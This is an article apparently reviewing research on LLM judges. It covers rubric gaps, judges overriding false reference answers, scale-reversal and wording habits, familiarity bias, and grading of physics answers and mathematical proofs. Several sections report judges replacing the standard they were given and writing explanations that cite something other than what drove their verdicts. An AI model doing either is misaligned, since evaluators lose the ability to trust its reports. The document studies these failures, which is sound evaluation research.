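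Writing the missing rule into the prompt worked for GPT-6.1 Sol on TradeoffBench, but it worked less well on the real answer pairs in MultiPref. On 23 of those pairs, all four people saw a conflict. When explicitly told to withhold a verdict in conflicts, GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid outputs on these 23 pairs, and three smaller reasoning models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. These verdicts did not break the rule, because the judges had scored one answer as dominating the other, so by their own scores there was no conflict to report. Checking the verdicts against those scores would have found nothing wrong.

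### Making the added premise visible

As a remedy, Pan and colleagues propose "identified-first evaluation", which divides a verdict into parts that an evaluator can check separately. The judge, or a person, scores the two answers on each criterion. Ordinary software then uses the test above to compute whether the rubric supports a winner. If it doesn't, the result stays open unless the evaluator adds a premise, such as a limit on the weights, and records it. Finally, the evaluator compares a sample of the verdicts with those of the people whose judgment the system is meant to reproduce.

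HUMAINE, a set of human comparisons of model conversations, has scores on four criteria and an overall winner for each comparison. Dominance alone decides 78.0% of the 30,425 comparisons that Pan and colleagues used for testing. They then declared a premise that each criterion must carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, the worst weighting for A gives B's criterion 40%. A still leads by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the premise settles the case. If two criteria favour A, one favours B and the fourth is tied, A's lead can fall to 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, and the case stays open.

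This premise decided 756 more comparisons, bringing the share decided to 80.5%. Where the human rater had picked a winner, the added verdicts contradicted that choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts based on dominance.

Recording a premise also lets people object to it. Someone who cares more about safety might let the trust, ethics and safety criterion carry up to 55% of the weight. If that is the only criterion against the majority, the majority's lead can be as low as 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. Under this premise, 238 of the 756 added verdicts become open cases again. A judge that counted criteria without recording its premise would have decided all 238, and nobody would have known that the safety criterion went against the verdict.

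Even with this method, a verdict can follow perfectly from the rubric and still differ from the one the intended person would give. Pan and colleagues show this using MultiPref, without a language model. When they applied the dominance rule to each rater's own criterion scores in 2,707 comparisons, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice 16 times (0.6%). When they replaced those scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, the result contradicted the original rater's choice 780 times (28.8%). Substituting a single other rater's scores had about the same effect, so averaging did not cause the increase.

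The 0.6% is probably too low, because someone who has already settled on a winner may well score the criteria to match. The 28.8% is a fair warning about LLM judges, which also score on someone else's behalf. When GPT-6.1 Sol gave criterion scores and a verdict together on a fresh set of MultiPref pairs, 55 of its 153 verdicts contradicted the overall choice of the human rater used for comparison. When it gave only the scores and software computed the verdict, 56 of 153 did. Identified-first evaluation shows where a verdict came from, but in this test it did not bring the verdicts closer to human judgment.

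It also assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. If a dangerous answer should lose no matter how helpful it is, the rubric would need a different rule.

### Do human graders handle the gap better?

People who agree on every criterion can still disagree about the winner. All four raters saw the same conflict between criteria on 23 MultiPref pairs, and they chose opposite winners on seven of them. They never did so on the 50 pairs where they agreed that one answer dominated or that the two were equal. Different people evidently weigh conflicting criteria differently.

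Expert graders with an official marking scheme can disagree too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council and 26 LLM judges mark the same 15 bar-exam essays. Every grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay. The examiners had written the questions and did not coordinate their marking beforehand.

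The regulation sorts essays by whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer scores 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The regulation doesn't specify how to score an essay that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Three of the 15 essays did this when they correctly answered a question about a company director's authority but left out the exception for people who deal with the company in good faith.

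| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A treated the omission as nearly fatal, while examiners B and C treated it as a modest flaw. The three LLM judges that the researchers studied most closely gave 5.5 or 6 in seven of nine cases. These scores fell between examiner A's and those of the other two examiners, but much closer to the other two. All nine of the LLM judges' written justifications mentioned the missing section, so the difference from examiner A was in how much the omission lowered the score.

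The wider panel also mostly sided with the lenient examiners, B and C. Akarajaradwong and colleagues averaged each judge's scores on the three essays and counted an average of 5 or more as in or near B and C's range. Of the 26 judges, 22 met that cut-off, three fell in the middle, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, though it gave one of the essays 5.5. The cut-off is generous, since B and C gave 6 to 8, but 16 judges had averages inside that narrower range. The pattern held across developers, model sizes and prices.

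Nearly all of the LLM judges' apparent advantage in consistency over the examiners came from agreeing on a point that the regulation leaves open. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several graders and, like Cohen's kappa, equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Over all 15 essays, it was 0.77 for the three main LLM judges and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed essays, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73.

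On this evidence, the individual examiners did no better than the LLM judges. Each gave a definite mark to an essay that the regulation didn't cover. The marking scheme has no label for such a case, so neither people nor models could have used one. But the examiners disagreed, and anyone comparing their marks of 1, 7 and 8 would have looked for the reason. An evaluator who replaced them with three LLM judges would have seen marks of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 and looked no further. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge for its agreement with the average human mark makes this problem worse, because a judge that shared the minority's reading would score badly and be rejected.

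The dispute in this small study concerns three essays on one question, and only one examiner took the strict view. A larger panel might show that the view is common among Thai examiners or that only this examiner holds it. The evidence that LLM judges cluster is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how human examiners would divide.

### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

The Thai exam's graders had no shared habit for handling the missing citation. When human raters do share such a habit, they can agree with one another even if the written rubric is vague, and a judge that has only the rubric may disagree with all of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked for signs of this in seven sets of human ratings, covering student essays, chatbot conversations and other answers. It compared the ratings with the verdicts of three LLM judges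 and of two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On all seven sets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

The clearest example is grammar in essays by school-age learners of English. The five levels of the scale differ mainly in words of quantity, from errors "throughout", through "many", "some" and "minimal" errors, to "few or no errors". The descriptions don't define how many errors count as "some" for a learner of this age, though the human raters presumably knew from their training with such essays. The LLM judges and Jev, one of the decision models, rated the essays one to two levels too low on average. They matched the human label at most 19% of the time, while the two human raters matched each other about 50% of the time. On cohesion, where the descriptions name identifiable features such as transitional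 words, the same four judges matched the human label 36% to 45% of the time, and the human raters matched each other 45% of the time.

In a second example, human raters scored how engaging chatbot replies were in two sets of conversations, using the same three-level scale with the same wording. On one set, the four judges' scores were close to the human ratings or slightly below them. On the other, they were 0.7 to 1.0 levels below the human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters were comparing each reply with the others in its set, although the rubric doesn't mention comparison.

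In some cases the human raters seem to have departed from the rubric. Two of three gave the top factual rating, "entirely accurate", to an answer claiming that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. The judges rated it only partially accurate, which was correct under the rubric's wording. Adjusting a judge to match such human ratings would teach it to overlook errors.

The test for a supported verdict can't detect the problem these unwritten conventions cause, because it takes the criterion scores as given and here the scores themselves may be wrong. A judge can apply a complete rule for combining criteria and still reach the wrong verdict because it reads "some errors" differently from the people who made the labels.

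The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Rao and Callison-Burch call it exploratory because they inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and ran no experiment that supplied the missing information. The judges might instead be reluctant to give high marks, or they might share a bias from similar training data. Results from the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, also fit the explanation poorly. It departed from the human labels in the same direction as the LLM judges on only four of the seven apparent conventions. In one of its settings, it matched the essay labels across all traits 51.0% of the time, close to the human rate of 51.4%, although it had the same written descriptions as the other judges and no sample essays. Perplexity has disclosed nothing about the model's training that explains this result.

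Rao and Callison-Burch propose two tests that would help explain why the judges mark essays too low. One is to give the judges sample essays for each level. If the judges lack the trained raters' sense of scale, the samples should raise the scores they give. The other is to give the written rubric to people with no rater training. If they also mark the essays too low, the rubric is missing something that the trained raters knew.

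## Why does a judge replace the standard it was given?

A judge sometimes gives the wrong verdict even when the instructions settle it, as the TradeoffBench judges did when they counted criteria despite a rule against it. The judge may rely on what it learned in training over the reference answer. It may also assume that a number or phrase has its usual meaning, or favour text that looks familiar. Its written explanation might show which of these happened, but only if it describes how the judge really reached its verdict.

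### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

A reference answer should make factual grading easy, because the judge only has to check whether the candidate answer agrees with it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges still do this when the reference is false. The questions and the form of the candidate answers are ordinary, and only the reference differs from what the judge would expect.

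They took about 3,450 questions from four factual datasets and gave each question a second, swapped reference. For "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", the original reference is Shere Khan and the swapped one is Bing Russell. GPT-4o then wrote a one-sentence candidate answer to match each reference. If the reference says Bing Russell, the judge should pass the Bing Russell answer and fail the Shere Khan answer, whatever it knows about the book. The main measure is the accuracy lost in the swap:

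RPAG = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

RPAG stands for "reference-polarity accuracy gap". A random swap uses an answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from elsewhere in the dataset. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

The losses were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns below split the errors under random swaps into two kinds, using the accuracies Lee and colleagues report for each combination of reference and answer.

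| Judge | RPAG, random swap | RPAG, plausible swap | Failed answers that matched the swapped reference | Passed original answers that didn't match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 86% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 40.0 | 10.4 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1% | 8% |

These judges replaced the standard in different ways. GPT-4o mostly behaved as if an answer had to be both true and consistent with the reference, so when the reference was false it rejected nearly every answer. The small reasoning model behaved as if either was enough. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to ignoring the reference and grading on truth. A team couldn't tell from the drop in accuracy alone whether its judge had become too strict or too lenient.

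Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem. That holds for model size. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ordinary 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 lost 28.9 points under random swaps, and the 4-billion-parameter one lost 23.7. But the reasoning version of the larger model lost only 7.2, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. The failure therefore seems to occur mostly in older models and models that don't reason before answering.

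Asking an older model to reason does not reliably help. When the prompt told GPT-4o to write out its reasoning first, its loss on SciQ fell from 22.0 to 17.8 points under plausible swaps but rose from 48.7 to 66.2 under random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 of the random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the model openly overrode the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. Explicitly telling the model to rely only on the reference helped more, but still left a loss of 34.1 points.

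### Is stored knowledge really the cause?

Further results also point to stored knowledge. Swapping in a famous person's name caused larger losses than swapping in an obscure one. A judge's stored knowledge can rule out Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but it gives little reason to rule out someone it doesn't cover. Losses were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

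For the third, Lee and colleagues took the questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. RPAG fell almost to zero. They read this as evidence that judges follow the procedure well when the reference agrees with their beliefs and fail when it doesn't.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the results on these questions, where the *original* reference contradicts the judge's belief. Accuracy was about equal under the original and swapped references. If contradiction were enough to cause the failure, accuracy should have dropped under the original references and stayed high under the swapped ones, making RPAG clearly negative. Perhaps the judges held these beliefs weakly, or the original reference was at least a sensible answer. For example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference for "separation of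 church and state" was "separationism", and a judge might plausibly accept either.

Lee and colleagues kept only the plausible swaps that all 13 judges rejected as answers to the question, yet most judges lost far less accuracy on these than on random swaps. This is further evidence that a judge probably follows the reference unless it is very sure of its own answer or finds the reference absurd.

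This would also explain why the judges in Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiments usually followed references that contained deliberate mistakes. The questions were hard, so the judges had little firm knowledge that could conflict with the reference. The explanation is mildly encouraging for evaluators who use references to keep a judge up to date, because a judge is more likely to accept a new officeholder's name than a new answer to a school science question.

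In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) saw a judge override its standard in a more natural setting. They had models answer questions from passages that might contradict the models' own knowledge, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers matched the expected ones. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with the human annotators averaged 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.90 among the humans.

One passage claimed that people can treat most toothaches at home, and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The expected answer was "yes". The candidate answer agreed but also repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked it incorrect, and its stated reason was that the advice was wrong and dangerous. Since that reason includes danger, training to reject unsafe text may have mattered as much as knowledge about teeth. The difference between 0.79 and 0.90 is only a rough indication of the size of the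 problem, because there were 50 examples and no count of how many disagreements had this cause.

Sun and colleagues also suggest that stronger models may be worse judges in this respect, but they tested GPT-5.2 on answering questions, not as a judge. When instructed to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its beliefs than if the passage agreed with them. GPT-5's nearly perfect results in Lee and colleagues' experiment count against extrapolating this finding to judging.

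A judge that marks the answer "Bing Russell" incorrect is right about *The Jungle Book*, and an evaluator would want to know about mistakes in the reference set. But a bare "incorrect" could mean either that the answer doesn't match the reference or that the judge rejected the reference as wrong, and these problems need different fixes.

### Habits attached to numbers

Most rating scales in a model's training data probably give the best work the highest number. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the descriptions of quality alone. Only the form of the rubric is new, since the answers and the criteria stay the same. On a five-point scale, they convert each reversed score s back to the usual direction with 6 − s, so a judge that follows the descriptions should end up with the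 same grade as before.

Judges don't always repeat their own scores, even with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. So Kim and colleagues also ran the normal scale twice, and measured how much less often the grades matched after a reversal than after a plain repeat:

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 2 points in 30. These are the results for five of the judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries:

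| Judge | Same grade on a plain repeat | Same grade after reversal | Deficit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78% | 71% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma gives almost the same judgments each time when the scale stays the same, so reversing the scale reduced its consistency four times as much as GPT-5.4's, even though the two look equally robust in the third column.

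The judges evidently followed the reversed scale most of the time but still changed some of their grades. On SummEval, their rankings of summarising systems under the original and reversed scales had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. If they had kept writing the old numbers, the reversal would have turned the rankings upside down. On another benchmark, though, GPT-4o-mini's correlation fell to 0.29.

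GPT-4o-mini, at least, was applying two fairly stable standards, one for each scale, rather than merely being confused by the new one. When Kim and colleagues ran both versions twice on a subset of SummEval, its judgments matched 90% of the time between runs on the normal scale and 87% on the reversed scale, but only 65% across the two scales. The prompts differed only in their numbering.

Kim and colleagues note that the deficit doesn't distinguish between causes. A change from 4 to 3 counts the same as a change from 5 to 1, so a judge that occasionally forgets the reversal and a judge that shades many grades slightly could have the same deficit. For six of the seven judges, the deficit was smallest for consistency, where the judge can compare a summary with its source, and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges hold to a criterion better when they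 can check it against something outside themselves. But on the other benchmark with separate criteria, safety had the second-largest deficit even though its criteria are fairly explicit, which doesn't fit the hypothesis.

### Predicting the verdict without the answer

A judge might also react habitually to the wording of a criterion. If so, its verdict should be predictable from the criterion alone. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, mainly using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which clinicians wrote specific pass-or-fail criteria. Qwen2.5-7B judged the responses of four models. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the response.

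The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88% for judgments of all four models. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on passes and fails, so always guessing the more common verdict scores 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because always guessing the more common verdict about Gemma's responses would have been right up to 89% of the time, while the classifier was right 83% of the time.

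A perfect judge could also produce this number, because most responses fail the hard criteria and pass the easy ones. A teacher who knows the exam questions can predict many of the marks without reading the answers. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this and ran two further tests in which difficulty alone can't explain the results.

In one, another model wrote two responses to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. A good judge should pass the first and fail the second. Qwen did so in 186 of 493 pairs (38%). It gave both responses the same verdict in 219 pairs, and in 88 it failed the first and passed the second. Relying only on the criterion's wording would produce identical verdicts, so it doesn't explain those 88 reversals. The judge may also have made other errors, or the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the responses may not always have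 followed its instructions. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but don't give an error rate.

In the other test, they kept the response and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed as expected for only 17% of Gemma's responses and 32% of Llama's. In nearly all the failures for Gemma, the judge marked the response as meeting neither the criterion nor its opposite.

A judge can be right to fail a response on both a criterion and its reversal. If a criterion says "advises the patient to see a doctor" and its reversal says "advises the patient not to see a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors fails both. The test works only where one of the two criteria must hold, as with "mentions the dose" and "does not mention the dose". Bagaria and colleagues don't report how many pairs were of this kind.

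The evidence for a wording habit is weaker than the evidence for a numbering habit, and it comes from one small judge that is now well behind the best models. Still, that judge gave the expected pair of verdicts much less than half the time in the first of the two paired tests, which is a problem for anyone using it.

### Does familiar text get better marks?

A judge might also favour whatever text it finds predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and for a text of N tokens

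perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token one tenth. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

Lee and colleagues list self-preference, the tendency of judges to favour their own answers or those of closely related models, among the biases documented by studies from 2024 and 2025. The familiarity hypothesis would explain this bias, because a model's own writing is predictable to it, so it could favour that writing without recognising it as its own. If the hypothesis is right, a good answer in an unfamiliar style would also lose marks, even if the rubric didn't mention style.

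A preference for familiar text is hard to distinguish from a preference for good text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five judges compare summaries by language models with summaries by older software that copies sentences from the source. The judges chose the language model's summary almost every time, and one of the closest results was 970 to 30. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, but Tapwal and colleagues point out that the language models' summaries were also more fluent and covered more of the source.

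Lee and colleagues' swapped references raise a similar problem. A judge might reject "Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell" because it is false or because it is a very surprising string of words. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o usually marked the unsurprising answer, Shere Khan, wrong too when the reference answer was Bing Russell. GPT-4o had also written all the candidate answers, and their familiar style didn't stop it from rejecting answers.

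A proper test of the familiarity explanation would vary truth and predictability separately, using true answers in unusual wording and false answers in predictable wording, and record the judge's perplexity on each. None of these experiments did that, so the explanation is plausible, but they don't directly support it.

### Do explanations reveal the standard?

An evaluator can tell from a judge's explanations that it replaced the standard only if those explanations give the real reasons for its verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues use the term "rationalization bias" for the tendency to write persuasive explanations that cite something other than what drove the decision.

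The test for this was to change something that should not matter. In the main experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The judges were five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They saw each pair with no labels, with labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to older software, with those labels swapped, or with uninformative badges. The pairs are familiar in subject and form, so only the irrelevant label is new. The table shows how often, in 1,000 comparisons, each judge preferred summary 1 when asked directly for a verdict and a short explanation.

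| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as the language model's | Summary 2 labelled as the language model's | Uninformative badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Irrelevant labels clearly changed the verdicts, but not in the way one would expect from a judge that prefers language models. Such a judge should switch to summary 2 when the labels change places. All five judges still preferred summary 1. So the labels had an effect, and the judges mostly weren't acting on what the labels said. (The prompt allowed ties, and with this prompt no judge ever declared one.)

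The evidence about the explanations is harder to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues looked at cases in which the verdict stayed the same with exchanged labels, and compared the two explanations using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Their measure of change is

change = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The measure runs from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for opposite ones, and they report values of about 0.75 to 0.81. By this formula, 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be extraordinary for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which they also define. Either way, different wording in the explanations doesn't by itself show that a judge is inventing reasons, because a small change to a prompt often changes the wording of the output.

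A second measure tests whether the explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the label that the exchange favours than to that of the other label. Mistral scored highest, at about 0.43, followed by Llama at 0.25 to 0.35, with the others at 0.10 or less. But an explanation unrelated to the labels could still be closer to either description, so a score below 0.5 is weak evidence that the labels shaped the explanations. Showing an effect would require comparing these scores with scores for explanations written without labels.

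The clearest sign that judges' reasons are unstable comes from a test in which judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and were then told the original labels. With the ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries were the same. Some of this may be because judges tend to change their answers after any correction, and when summaries are nearly identical, there is little basis for keeping the first verdict. Even so, the reasons judges gave for their first verdicts usually didn't prevent them from changing those verdicts.

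Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency did not fix this. With that prompt, Gemma judged 840 of the 1,000 unlabelled pairs to be ties. Adding labels reduced the ties to 215 and increased the number of pairs in which Gemma chose summary 1 from 97 to 680.

"Proof-Before-Preference" did much better. The judge first writes notes on each criterion with quotations, then scores the summaries using only those notes, and gives its verdict last. With this method, Gemma declared 937 ties without labels and 925 with them, and the five judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts after the labels were revealed. But nearly all these pairs really were ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have looked even more robust. To show that it is robust, the method would need to do equally well on pairs with a clear winner. Tapwal and colleagues also ran each condition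 only once and report no confidence intervals.

An explanation can still be useful when the judge departs from the standard because of something it believes. GPT-4o's explanations described the Bing Russell reference as wrong and the toothache advice as dangerous, so a reader of either could tell that the judge had stopped following the reference. Lee and colleagues selected their 50 cases because written reasoning had changed the verdict, so those cases can't show how often explanations reveal such a departure. A numbering habit is harder to detect by reading, because an explanation can describe a summary accurately and still end in a grade that would have been different on the reversed scale. To detect the habit, an evaluator has to change the numbers and check whether the grade changes.

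## What happens to answers that take an unexpected form?

An LLM judge can mark down a correct answer because the answer's wording, rounding or method is unusual. But the judge may also mark every answer strictly, or lack the subject knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. An experimenter could test whether the unusual form is the cause by giving the judge ordinary and unusual correct answers to the same questions and comparing the marks. Studies of realistic grading rarely do this, so the cause usually has to be inferred from other evidence.

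### Correct physics answers that got zero

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. Most questions were worth one or two marks. Three people marked the same answers, and their majority mark was the standard. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately false one. The table shows the models' average error as a percentage of the available marks.

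| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2 | 7.0 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 36.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |

Individual human markers differed from the majority by 5.1% on average, so the best judges came fairly close when they had the correct solution.

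Yeadon and colleagues then looked at answers to which all five judges gave full marks and human markers gave zero, or the reverse. Without the correct solution, the judges all over-credited 13 answers and under-credited nine. Giving them the solution cut the number of over-credited answers to two but raised the number of under-credited answers to 12.

The judges under-credited three kinds of answers: rough estimates, numbers that differed from the textbook's only by rounding, and sound explanations in unexpected words. The estimates were for questions such as how many books a library can hold, where any figure of about the right size is acceptable. In a rounding case, the question asked how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field. The textbook answer is 9.4 yards. GPT-3.5 answered 9.361 yards, which is more exact, but all five judges gave it zero.

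Yeadon and colleagues' own examples don't fit well with their conclusion that the judges insisted on an exact match. They present the 9.361 answer as an example from the marking without a solution, when the judges had no 9.4 to match it against. With a solution in the prompt, the same judges gave full marks to a force of 5,882 newtons when the correct value was 5,760. The relative error in that answer was about five times as large, and its derivation was also wrong. The judges returned only a number, with no written reasons to check. Yeadon and colleagues also print only the final figure of the 9.361 answer, so it may have lost the mark for something else in it.

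Unanimous zeros for correct answers were rare, since even 12 cases are under 2% of the 652 answers to which people gave full marks. The average errors show the solution's effect more clearly. On those 652 answers, the error of the five judges' mean mark was 7.9% without a solution and 8.4% with the correct one. On the other 499 answers, the overall averages imply that the error fell from about 19% to about 8%. The solution therefore reduced the average error only on answers that had something wrong with them. A reference helps a judge find mistakes, but it doesn't show how far a correct answer may depart from it. The judges' instructions told them to credit a correct alternative method, but also to be strict about what earned credit.

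Some of the "over-credited" answers may have been unexpected but deserved credit. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 gave 4,198,320 newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The textbook's answer of 28 million newtons includes the air pressing down on the water. The word "total" supports the textbook's reading, but a generous examiner might accept either. If a judge gives GPT-3.5's answer zero after seeing the solution, the reason is the textbook's reading of the question rather than an error in calculation.

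The rounding and wording cases look like failures to recognise a correct answer, while the failures on estimates could also come from a lack of knowledge about what range is reasonable. The experiment can't separate these causes because it didn't also test each answer in a more conventional form. The judges also had to give a mark without writing any reasoning. In a pilot test with DeepSeek-V3.2, asking for written reasoning reduced the average error, so judges that can reason in writing may do better.

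### When the supplied solution is false

DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering each correct one in a simple way, such as multiplying the result by ten or reversing its sign. On the 652 fully correct answers, the five judges then took off between 29% and 60% of the available marks on average. On five questions worth several marks, every judge gave zero to an answer that human markers had marked fully correct.

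In Lee and colleagues' experiment with swapped references on factual questions, by contrast, several judges ignored the false reference and passed the true answer. One likely reason is that the falsehood was easy to see. A judge can reject Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy at a glance, but it has to do the calculation to notice that a force is ten times too large. The physics judges were also told to mark strictly against the solution, and they were newer than most of the judges in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-5 also followed the reference.

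The physics test also covers only half of what Lee and colleagues tested. It shows that judges reject correct answers that disagree with a false solution, but it doesn't test whether they would accept wrong answers that agree with it. These judges may accept any answer that matches the solution, or they may also require the answer to be true, as GPT-4o seemed to in the factual test.

### When the statement to be proved is false

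In mathematics, the best response to a question is sometimes to show that the question is wrong. This happened in the proofs that Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected for *QEDBENCH*. Five models tried to prove 272 statements from late-undergraduate and early-graduate mathematics. Forty-eight experts, who spent over 1,000 hours on the task, and seven LLM judges graded the proofs. The experts graded from 0 to 1, and 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

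The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, and the judges passed between 72.2% and 90.2%. The table splits the disagreements for three judges.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Passed, of those the experts failed | Failed, of those the experts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other columns and the experts' pass rate.)

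DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because the proofs it wrongly passed partly offset the ones it wrongly failed. It disagreed with the experts on about one proof in five, slightly more often than GPT-5.2 Pro did. Gonzalez and colleagues also report that some judges inflated scores by as much as 0.18 to 0.36, but these are the largest gaps in single disciplines, and the overall gaps are smaller.

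In complex analysis, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs lower than the experts did, by 0.14 and 0.15 on average. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted proofs that left out standard steps, while the judges required every step to be written down. If so, the judges were penalising a form of proof that the rubric permits, since it allows authors to skip steps that are trivial to a specialist. The explanation is untested, because nobody gave the judges the same proofs with the missing steps filled in.

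At least two of the 272 statements were false. One was in abstract algebra, and a solver "proved" it by falsely claiming that polynomials in two variables have a certain property. An expert gave this proof zero. Nearly all the judges gave scores of 0.9 to invented proofs of the statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro called one argument mathematically sound. The judges either failed to check a false step or didn't know that it was false. An unfamiliar form can't have misled them, because these proofs looked conventional.

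The other statement was that a network's minimum spanning tree, a set of links that connects every point with the lowest total weight, is unique if and only if two properties hold. One direction is false, and a solver gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 scored the response 0.75, with the justification that the solver had refuted the statement when the task was to prove it. Gemini 3 Pro scored it 0.9 and gave a similar reason for the deduction.

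Gonzalez and colleagues present this as judges penalizing a solver for telling the truth, but the experts' comments make the case less clear. An expert gave only 0.25 to GPT-5 Pro's response to the same problem. The response correctly said that the statement was false, but then claimed to prove that the second property alone was equivalent to having a unique tree, which is also false. DeepSeek-V3's justification praises this second claim as accurate. If the judge and the expert were grading the same response, the judge's score was three times the expert's, so it was too generous overall even though the judge deducted marks for the one thing the solver got right.

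The justifications are also weak evidence about what caused the deductions, because the judges wrote them after giving their scores. The rubrics may be partly responsible for the deductions. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem and the experts revised it, but a rubric that lists the steps of a proof may not cover a refutation. Gonzalez and colleagues don't count how often judges penalised correct refutations, so these examples show only that it can happen.

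Two other mathematics benchmarks avoid the problem by telling the judge in advance that the statement to be proved is false. *BrokenMath* (2025) asks models to prove statements that its makers deliberately made false. Its judge's prompt includes the original true statement and its solution, so the judge only has to check whether the solver noticed the error and repaired it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tells its judge that the quality of the proof attempt doesn't matter, and a solver gets full credit for explicitly pointing out the error.

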